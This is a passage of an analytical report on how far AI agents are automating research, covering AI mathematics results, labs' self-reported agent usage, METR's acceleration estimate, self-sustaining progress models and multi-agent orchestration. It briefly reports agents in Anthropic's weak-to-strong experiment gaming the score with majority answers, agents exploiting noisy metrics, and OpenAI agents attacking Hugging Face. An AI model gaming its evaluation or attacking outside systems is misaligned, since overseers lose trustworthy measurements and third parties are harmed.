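The successful attempts were cheap, but Astra also made 172 attempts at the other problems and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test. Spending over ten times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five.

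A newer model made a larger difference. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from a collection of proofs that OpenAI released that month. This suggests that a better reasoner helped more with these problems than repeated attempts by the same one. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI did not have to work within Epoch AI's budget. It is also weak evidence about coordination, because repeated attempts are different from a team that shares what it learns.

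### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The October proofs came from an unreleased model. OpenAI began training it on 28 August 2026, and by 21 September it had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. On 6 October, the company published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

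International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each of the 372 counts as one of those problems, the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of them. This is a success rate only if the results are correct, and many manuscripts claim only partial progress.

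OpenAI had Lean proofs for the main results of 300 of 719 manuscripts, or about 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Verge. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. These corrections give only a minimum count of the mistakes, because nobody could have read the rest of the manuscripts in two days.

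Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

Other mathematicians have found the results useful anyway. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, told the Financial Times that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him several technical difficulties in his own work, though he was not sure that anyone understood the proof, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). If the proof is wrong, whatever Kim builds on it may fail too.

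It is also unclear how original the models' ideas are. Scientific American reported that experts who studied an earlier paper of nearly 250 pages by GPT-6 Astra found that two of its most exciting results used ideas from recent work without proper credit. OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade. Combining other people's ideas is a normal part of research and would still speed it up, but a laboratory that relied on it would keep needing new ideas from other sources.

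### What a computer check establishes

Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but somebody still has to check that it proves the right statement. The accompanying paper may also give a different argument from the Lean proof. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, together with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof did not match the published solution. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

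Proofs take longer to check without Lean. On 26 October, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe fundamental forces, rests on a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists is withholding the 1,147-page proof until they are convinced it is correct. OpenAI immediately published the other results it announced that day, including a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how quickly computers can solve certain problems. It asked a group that includes the scientists who proposed the hypothesis to examine and explain the disproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*.

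On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, and Alpöge said he did not fully understand it.

The people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, declared the proof correct the next day. Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they reached this conclusion:

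1. Experts had already examined Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that his theorem was the same as Mathlib's statement.
4. Several independently written programs checked the proof and accepted it.

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce two shorter versions. One has about 300,000 lines and is easier to read. The other has about 76,000, excluding comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the 76,000-line version and found no errors. He has also published a 265-page explanation of the ideas behind the proof, which he wrote with help from several AI models and which is still incomplete, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

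Automatic checking therefore removed most of the delay in finding out whether the result was true. Understanding the result is taking longer, which matters for further research because mathematicians had long worked on the assumption that the hypothesis was true and mainly wanted a proof for its ideas. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said they had wanted to know why it was true, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

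### Who chose the direction

Alpöge says that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and that Claude then got well ahead of him and supplied key steps. For example, Claude suggested how long to make a chain of mathematical transformations that the argument depends on, according to International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). This is one person's account of one project, but it suggests that human judgement about direction was still useful even where the model was the stronger mathematician.

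The other mathematical results are weak evidence of whether AI can choose worthwhile problems. Bloom selected the Erdős problems, and OpenAI gave its model a list of 4,000. The models had to choose their own methods, which takes tactical taste. For instance, Astra had to decide whether to look for a proof or a counterexample, and it found both. However, a bad choice of method in mathematics wastes few resources compared with a large training run.

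Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that judgement will become the scarcer resource in mathematics. AI could generate hundreds of thousands of variations on a theorem, and somebody would have to recognise the few that mattered. The article is an opinion piece, but OpenAI's release has already given mathematicians more results than they can easily absorb.

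AI systems' results on direct tests of research taste are less impressive than their results in mathematics. In *TASTE*, even the best model agreed with experienced researchers less often than other researchers would. But the test measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which ideas will succeed.

### Predicting which ideas will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model could predict which of two competing ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. They collected pairs of ideas from AI conference papers, such as two methods for getting past a model's safety training. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs, let it search for related papers, and tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the original model's training data ended.

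| Who made the predictions | Pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained system | Full test set | 77% |
| Untrained leading models, such as o3 | Full test set | About 50%, the same as guessing |
| Trained system | Language-processing pairs | 64.4% |
| Human experts | Language-processing pairs | 48.9% |
| Trained system | Unpublished ideas | 63.6% |

Surprisingly, the 25 experts did no better than guessing. They may have lacked the time or specialist knowledge to judge every pair. Experienced researchers may also be much worse at predicting results than they think, and their value may come from other abilities.

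The gap between the trained and untrained systems is more important for forecasts of AI progress. If training on a few thousand examples can turn guesses into useful predictions, models may be poor at this task mainly because nobody has trained them for it. AI companies have records of far more experiments, including failed ones, than appear in published papers. But the trained system was less accurate on unpublished ideas, so its skill may carry over only partly to new research.

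Predicting outcomes is also a narrower skill than setting a direction. Suppose a laboratory is considering two ideas. Idea A has a 90% chance of making training 1% more efficient, and idea B has a 20% chance of making it 20% more efficient. Idea A will usually turn out better, so a good predictor asked which idea will do better should choose it. But the average gain is 4% from idea B and only 0.9% from idea A, so the laboratory should try idea B first unless idea B needs more than about four times as much experiment compute.

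A research director also has to come up with ideas and consider what the laboratory would learn if they failed. A disappointing result that rules out a whole family of methods can be more useful than a small improvement. A system like the one Wen and colleagues built could help a laboratory save experiment compute by discarding weak proposals, but someone would still have to supply the proposals and decide their purpose.

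### Carrying a project through

An agent can do individual research tasks well and still fail to combine them into sound research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would succeed, and the authors may have favoured their own ways of answering the questions. But the failures fit the distinction between execution and judgement, because the agents could do the practical work of a project without reaching a result that the people who knew the question best would accept.

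Anthropic had much better results with a question that had a numerical measure of success. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), it gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a capable model using only the answers of a weaker one that often makes mistakes. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AIs more capable than themselves.

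The measure of success was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

performance gap recovered = (score achieved − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% with perfect supervision, a method that gets the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in about 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

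The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit a method to be scored at any time. They made less progress when they all started from the same point, because they quickly settled on similar ideas. Giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction helped. This is evidence that copies of one model think alike, and that a laboratory can reduce the problem with a simple change in how it organises them.

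The agents' best method worked less well outside the conditions in which they developed it. It recovered 94% of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47% on new coding tasks. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own training systems. Some agents also tried to raise the score without solving the problem. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually right, and used that answer instead of the weak model's supervision.

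The comparison with people was also uneven, because the human researchers had much less time than the agents and worked mainly on known methods. Anthropic's researchers had already done an important part of the research by choosing a question whose answer could be reduced to one number.

### How much depends on checkable answers

AI models now look strong at solving well-defined problems, including some that people have failed to solve for decades. They seem weaker at choosing research directions, and the evidence that they can interpret open-ended results is poor. The strongest results come from work where a computer can check the answer, so part of the difference may be due to better checking rather than easier reasoning.

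Running many copies of an AI system can partly make up for weak individual reasoning, but only if the laboratory can recognise correct answers. If one attempt has a 1% chance of solving a problem and attempts succeed independently, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution. An exact check would identify any solution immediately. Without one, the laboratory has 100 plausible answers, of which on average one is correct.

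More attempts help much less when every copy of the model is missing the same idea. Astra's 172 failed attempts on the Erdős problems are consistent with this. A laboratory facing such a problem needs a better model or a new approach, even if it can check answers perfectly.

Much of AI research produces results that are harder to check than a Lean proof but easier to check than an answer to an open question. Laboratories can measure whether a model trains faster or scores higher on a benchmark, but the measurements are noisy, and agents can find ways to exploit them. A method may also work only on small models, as Anthropic's experience with weak-to-strong supervision suggests.

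## What AI laboratories' records show about the present constraint

OpenAI and Anthropic already use large numbers of agents on their own research, so their internal records come closer than any benchmark to showing what limits that research. But each company is reporting on itself and chooses which records to publish. Most of the records measure activity, such as running time and lines of code, because activity is much easier to measure than progress.

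### What the companies count

OpenAI published its figures on 6 September 2026, and Anthropic published its own on 17 September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* summarises Anthropic's figures. Every figure in the table is self-reported.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (mid-August) | Agents' total running time in eight-hour days, compared with the human labour of the research organisation |
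| OpenAI | More than $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 for the heaviest-using tenth | Computing for agents, at the prices outside customers pay |
| OpenAI | Over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help | Tasks with at least one intervention, where the hours are the estimated time a person would take |
| Anthropic | Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development (August), up from under 1% in February | Work where Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises |
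| Anthropic | About 30,000 agents at any one time (August) | Agents doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform |

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea adds a full agent-workday, about fifty times as much as one that finishes a day's coding in ten minutes. The ratio of agent running time to human working time has grown quickly; it was below one until June.

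Spending grew even faster. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending rises from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 in late August. His best guess is that spending rose because staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers found much more work for agents as soon as the agents became more capable. The newer model may also cost more per token, so spending may have risen faster than use.

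OpenAI's claim to have reached its goal of an automated research intern is also based on its own measurements. The intern must handle well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The tasks in the table are shorter than that, and people still had to step in during most of the successful ones. OpenAI adds that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

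Anthropic's 26%, the share of work that Claude leads, comes from applying a scale developed by Epoch AI to Slack messages and other internal records. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, where collaborating means doing large parts of a task under close direction. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. A small improvement can sharply raise the share that Claude leads by moving many tasks up a level, so the rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude became 26 times as useful.

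### How much faster progress has become

The best estimate of the effect on progress comes from METR, an outside organization that had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks and published its conclusions on 5 November 2026. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani, reports that METR found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years to October 2025.

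METR's interval is wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess is that AI's help accounts for most of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI therefore probably contributed somewhat less than a doubling. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more in the document accompanying its model Claude Opus 5.5.

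METR's finding applies to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on messier work may have accelerated less. This matters because an agent can do very well on a numerical measure after people have chosen the question, as one did in Anthropic's experiment on weak-to-strong supervision. METR also warned that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

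Readers cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic removed much of what METR considered most informative. Some of the clearest evidence comes from unreleased models. Thezvi notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that the trend changed only once, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview.

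### Why so many agents might only double the pace

The standard law of research, in which labour has diminishing effects, predicts something close to a doubling even for companies with so many agents. If an agent-workday is worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays raise its research labour from 1 to 4.1. Research then goes 1.5 times as fast if λ, the parallelization penalty, is 0.3, twice as fast if λ is 0.5, and 2.7 times as fast if it is 0.7. The comparison with METR's estimate is rough because it uses one company's labour and another's progress.

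Anthropic's agents are harder to account for. If 30,000 agents run day and night, they do 90,000 eight-hour workdays every day. Suppose, for illustration, that they work beside 4,000 people. With λ at 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the original labour, so if the agents doubled it, they would be contributing as much as 12,000 extra people. Each agent-workday would then be worth about an eighth of a human one. That figure could result from low-value work, duplicated work or time spent waiting for experiments.

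A separate calculation using Amdahl's law gives a similar speedup. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. In a ten-day project with five days of implementation, making implementation eight times as fast saves a little over four days, which makes the whole project 1.8 times as fast. This probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that eight times as much code is eight times as useful.

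Agents may also run out of easy improvements. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Several well-known researchers have observed that AI contributes to research on its own but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Once agents have made the easy improvements, assigning more of them to the same problem adds little, although a more capable model may make harder improvements.

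### What each view predicts

A twofold speedup therefore fits all four views of what limits research. The views differ on what else the records should contain and on what would speed up research further.

| View | What the records should contain now | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Research needs both capabilities | A modest speedup, because people still direct the work and combine the results | A very large speedup from improving only one capability |
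| Judgement is scarce | Plentiful code and experiments, with a few people choosing among them | Agents choose experiments as well as the best researchers, but research goes no faster |
| Organisation is scarce | Repeated experiments, unread results and queues for approval | Reorganising the same agents makes little difference |
| Experiments, data and checking set the pace | Researchers waiting for computers, and progress that follows the supply of experiment compute | Progress accelerates while experiment compute stays fixed |

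The companies have published something relevant to every row, though never in the form that would test a view directly.

### Evidence about judgement

OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents used into six kinds of work: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, the agents used most of their tokens for code for research and infrastructure. By August, they were also giving much more technical help and monitoring many more experiments, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of their output.

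Tokens are a poor measure of who makes the decisions, so this is weak evidence for the judgement view, even though it looks like what that view predicts. Choosing an experiment may take a page of text, and carrying it out may take thousands. Planning seemed to take little separate time even for the researchers Owen interviewed, so it would probably be a small share of the tokens if agents did all of it. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities is better evidence, though it doesn't show whether agents would set them worse.

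A result from Anthropic points the other way. The company compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models. Cunningham and colleagues cite this as evidence for acceleration. If the decisions were mostly about the next step in a project, the test measured tactical taste and is weak evidence of how well Claude would choose a direction for the whole company.

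In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. That conclusion favours the judgement view more than the 64% result does, because it concerns the most important work. But contributing to model training also requires large experiments and cooperation between teams, so weak judgement is only one possible reason AI cannot yet do this alone.

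OpenAI's figure for how often people stepped in to help its agents is ambiguous in the same way. A person might step in because the agent reasoned badly (a reasoning problem), because it didn't know something that another team knew (a coordination problem), or because it needed permission to use more computers (a compute problem). A breakdown by reason would be much more useful for identifying the constraint.

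### Evidence about organisation and review

Anthropic expects human code review to run short across AI development, and by June 2026 this shortage was already the constraint in its own work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Anthropic called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. A July 2026 paper by He and colleagues describes the same pattern among 802 developers, whose merged work doubled while human review became the constraint.

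This evidence is consistent with either organisation or checking being the limit. The review queue is a problem of organisation if a company could safely let agents review most changes and send only the risky ones to people, but a problem of checking if nobody can trust agents to find the serious mistakes. Better reasoning would help in either case, because agents that made fewer mistakes would need less review.

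Researchers also have to coordinate many of the agents themselves. OpenAI reports that more of its researchers now run four or more agents at once, counting the agents that other agents start. Somebody has to give each group a goal and interpret its results, so human attention could limit the number of useful agents long before computing capacity does.

However, agents have removed some of the older work of organising research. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal support channel also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went. Those teams could spend the time on other improvements, and researchers presumably waited less for answers.

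### Evidence about computing power

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents may have made experiments easier to run, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly, and its figures do not show how much each contributed to the increase.

An interruption in OpenAI's research provides a better test. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra because of early evidence of dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the fall.

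Researchers therefore had other uses for most of the chips within a week. This suggests that worthwhile experiments were already waiting for computers, as expected on the compute view, but it does not show how valuable they were. A laboratory can always find something to run on idle chips. If the replacement experiments were much less useful than the Astra work, the shortage was less severe than one would infer from the figures.

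The share of research compute that OpenAI used to run coding agents also grew 100-fold over the six months to July 2026, according to a company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Chips that run agents cannot run experiments at the same time, so OpenAI presumably thought the agents' extra labour was worth more than the experiments it displaced. The share could still be small, though, since a 100-fold increase from 0.01% would bring it to only 1%.

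METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. The finding counts against the view that limits on experiment compute will soon halt the speedup. METR excluded training compute, but this is less relevant to that argument because a company can use far more computing power for experiments while its training runs keep growing on trend.

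### Whether the loop sustains itself

A company can double its pace while also hiring people and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask a harder question: would AI's help keep progress accelerating if the human staff and the supply of computing power stopped growing? They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and multiply three quantities:

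returns to research effort × effect of capability on research effort × effect of software efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, from the relationship between computing power and ECI scores. For progress to accelerate by itself, the second must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point has to raise research effort by more than about 15%.

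An example shows where the threshold comes from. When software becomes three times as efficient, a model gains about 7 ECI points. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort nearly triples, which is roughly the increase needed for the next tripling of efficiency to come as quickly as the last. If each point raises it by only 9%, effort less than doubles, and the next tripling takes longer.

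Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is at most about 9% for each point a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, which is about 9% a point when compounded evenly over the 16 points. To reach the threshold, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold.

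The estimate could be too high, because people tend to overrate how much AI helps them and because their labour is only one part of research effort. It could also be too low for the present, because it is an average and the gain per point may have risen recently. For example, if the first 8 points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last 8 accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 13% per point.

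The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of software progress ranging from 1.5 times a year, for training small models, to 10 times a year. If progress were tenfold and the assumed growth in research effort stayed the same, the returns to research effort would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%. If the 9% figure is right, the loop would already sustain itself. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase in computing for agents suggests that research effort is now growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold again.

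In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists call the numbers a very loose first draft. They do not think the evidence for any particular bottleneck is overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their calculation is most useful for identifying what to measure, especially how much more research a company gets done when it moves from one model to the next.

### What further data could settle

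Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are the easiest measurement to collect, but they are unreliable. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, warns that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers. METR's own survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, much lower than the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. The two groups did different work with different models, so the results of one survey can't be used to correct the other.

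The review also objects that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do all of it. Daniel Paleka similarly argues that AI's poor performance at autonomous research is little evidence about acceleration. An agent that could never finish a project alone might still halve the time every project takes. Tests in which agents fail at independent research, or need frequent help, are therefore only weak evidence about how much faster people can work with them.

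Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish three kinds of data: how fast software efficiency is growing inside the laboratory, how spending is divided among people, data, experiments and agents, and what share of technical advances AI produces. The spending data would help show whether experiments are crowding out thinking or the reverse. The data on AI's share of advances would bear most directly on the dispute about judgement, if the company also records who proposed each advance.

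*When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concluded that it may be difficult to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance. New evidence is hard to interpret, and even good data may leave people disagreeing, because someone who expects judgement to be the final bottleneck and someone who expects no bottleneck can both accept a twofold speedup today. The report still recommends collecting better indicators, since almost all the information now comes from patchy, voluntary releases by AI companies.

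The companies also have reasons to withhold the most useful details. McCandlish accepts that Anthropic's redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he argues that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would expose commercial secrets and could show other developers how to go faster.

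## Which capability comes first, and whether the two are separate

Companies seldom record whether a failure came from reasoning or from coordination, and the two abilities may overlap. Dividing a problem, assigning the parts and deciding which results to trust all take planning and judgement. If coordination is mostly reasoning applied to other agents' work, models that reason better will also coordinate better, and a laboratory won't need a separate breakthrough in coordination.

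### Whether better models are better managers

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as managers of other agents. The manager had to split up a task, create sub-agents, choose a model for each one, and combine their results. It could not use tools or answer the task itself, and every manager chose from the same pool of mostly small models. Score differences therefore come mainly from the manager. The table shows four of the ten, with scores out of 100.

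| Manager | Average of eight kinds of task | Hard mathematics | Finding the cause of a computer failure | Wide web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 83.0 | 10.0 | 38.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 | 60.0 | 5.5 | 31.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 | 57.1 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 69.0 | 0 | 11.3 |

GPT-5.4's average score was about twice that of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, when each managed the same pool of workers. Qwen3-30B's average was barely higher than the 24.4 that GPT-5-mini, the best worker, scored on its own. The average combines several kinds of score, so the exact ratio means little, but the results suggest that a weak manager can lose most of the benefit of having a team.

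But good reasoning about one kind of problem did not guarantee good management. Teams managed by Qwen3-30B did better than those managed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at hard mathematics but failed completely at finding the causes of computer failures. A manager that is good at mathematics may be able to put much of the solution into its instructions, but that doesn't help when the evidence is spread across records that only the sub-agents can read.

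An AI judge also graded how well the managers divided tasks, assigned the parts and combined the results. The managers consistently scored lowest on combining results. To do this, a manager has to decide which results to believe, so this weakness in coordination may partly be a weakness in reasoning.

Better models can also make hand-built structures unnecessary. Liu (2026), in *The Second Half of AI for Science*, describes a team that built elaborate pipelines and careful prompts to get good hypotheses for protein design. The next generation of GPT and Claude produced much better hypotheses with little of this help. Liu expects new models to do most of what such structures do now. This is one anecdote, and it concerns support for a model's thinking more than communication between agents.

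### Training a model to direct others

If managing is a skill like any other, a company can train a model to do it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a reward. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Kimi K2.5 was the only industrial case with openly disclosed training of this kind.

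According to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot trained only the manager and left the sub-agents unchanged. A team can reach the right answer even though some of its members made mistakes, which makes it hard to know whom to reward. The manager's reward had three parts:

reward = quality of the answer + a × reward for creating sub-agents + b × share of subtasks finished

Without the second part, the manager tended to revert to working as a single agent. But that part alone would let it earn rewards by creating many agents with nothing useful to do, so the third part rewards finished work. Moonshot reduced a and b to zero during training, so by the end the reward depended only on the answer.

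Moonshot also limited the number of steps. For each group of sub-agents working at the same time, it counted only the steps taken by the slowest one. Suppose three sub-agents need 10, 12 and 40 steps. With one step for the manager, the total is 41. Adding a fourth sub-agent saves nothing unless it shortens the 40-step job. Splitting that job evenly between two sub-agents cuts the total to 21. The limit therefore encourages the manager to find the part of the work that delays the whole group.

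Moonshot calls the resulting team an agent swarm. On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm scored 79.0, compared with 72.7 for a single agent. The swarm also reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. On Moonshot's own tests, which it designed to reward parallel work, the swarm scored 58.3 and the single agent scored 41.6.

The results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, are more informative. The K2.6 score in the table comes from The Decoder and the K3 score from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. All the scores are Moonshot's own figures.

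| System | BrowseComp score |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, one agent | 60.6 |
| Kimi K2.5, one agent that discards old material when it runs out of room | 74.9 |
| Kimi K2.5, agent swarm | 78.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.2 |
| Kimi K3, with room for a million tokens | 90.4 |

The swarm beat the ordinary single agent by 17.8 points, but a single agent that discarded old material gained 14.3 of those points. Much of the swarm's advantage therefore seems to come from keeping the manager's working memory from filling up, since each sub-agent reads its own sources and passes on only what matters. Kimi K3, a much larger model, later did better than the K2.5 swarm, apparently as a single agent. This fits Liu's expectation that new models absorb such structures, but K3's score does not show that it could match a swarm's speed.

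None of these comparisons measures the effect of the training. To measure that, Moonshot would have to compare the trained manager with an untrained one directing the same sub-agents. In *SwarmBench*, Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other manager, but its average score was the second lowest of the ten. It also saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The training may have been better at teaching K2.5 to start many agents than to use them well, although *SwarmBench* ran K2.5 in a different framework from Moonshot's.

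Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. K2.6, released in April 2026, can run up to 300 sub-agents at once, according to Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*. This is the product's limit, not a measure of how many agents a task can use productively.

### What a better model does not supply

Even an agent that reasons well may repeat another agent's failed experiment unless the two share notes. Teams also need tests that everyone trusts, tools that let them work on the same program, and rules about who may change it. A clever manager can ask for these things, but they have to exist outside any single instance.

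Liu, who expects models to take over much of what today's scaffolding does, makes this argument too. Liu says the speed of science depends on how quickly results travel, how much information is lost on the way, and how easily others can check and extend the results. Making one scientist ten times as clever would change none of these. Research papers lose much of the information because they turn a branching search into a tidy story and omit most of the failures.

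Liu and colleagues propose replacing the research paper with a package that holds the code, the evidence for each claim and a map of everything the researchers tried. They gave an AI system the same work in both forms. It answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly with the package and 72.4% with the paper. It reproduced the results 64.4% of the time with the package and 57.4% with the paper. Because the same system used both forms, the gain in understanding came from the record. Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain in reproduction partly to the limits of the model. They were testing their own proposal, but the results suggest that better shared records help more with passing on knowledge than with using it.

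Gao, Jin and colleagues found something similar when they added lessons from earlier runs to the managers' instructions. The managers improved on several tasks without further training. A laboratory could keep such lessons and give them to its next model.

Reasoning and coordination are therefore only partly separate. Managing other agents is largely a form of reasoning, and training can improve it. Shared records, tests and rules are separate from reasoning, though capable agents can build some of them. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, made their own message board. Better reasoning will probably improve coordination, but with a delay while somebody builds and tests what the agents need.

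### How many weak tries can make one good answer

Coordination can also make up for weak reasoning. The simplest method is to give many agents the same problem and keep the best answer. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Twenty weak reasoners would then do as well as one reasoner with an 88% chance of success, provided the laboratory can recognise the correct answer.

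The next table uses invented numbers to show what happens when one of the two conditions fails. In every column, a single try produces a correct answer 10% of the time.

| Number of tries | Independent tries, perfect check | Independent tries, imperfect check | Shared blind spot, perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 31% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% | 50% |

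The imperfect check accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the laboratory uses the first answer that passes. Wrong answers are nine times as common as correct ones, so half the answers that pass are wrong. With the shared blind spot, every copy lacks an idea it needs for half of the problems and has a 20% chance of solving each of the others per try. In both cases, the success rate can't exceed 50%, however many agents the laboratory adds.

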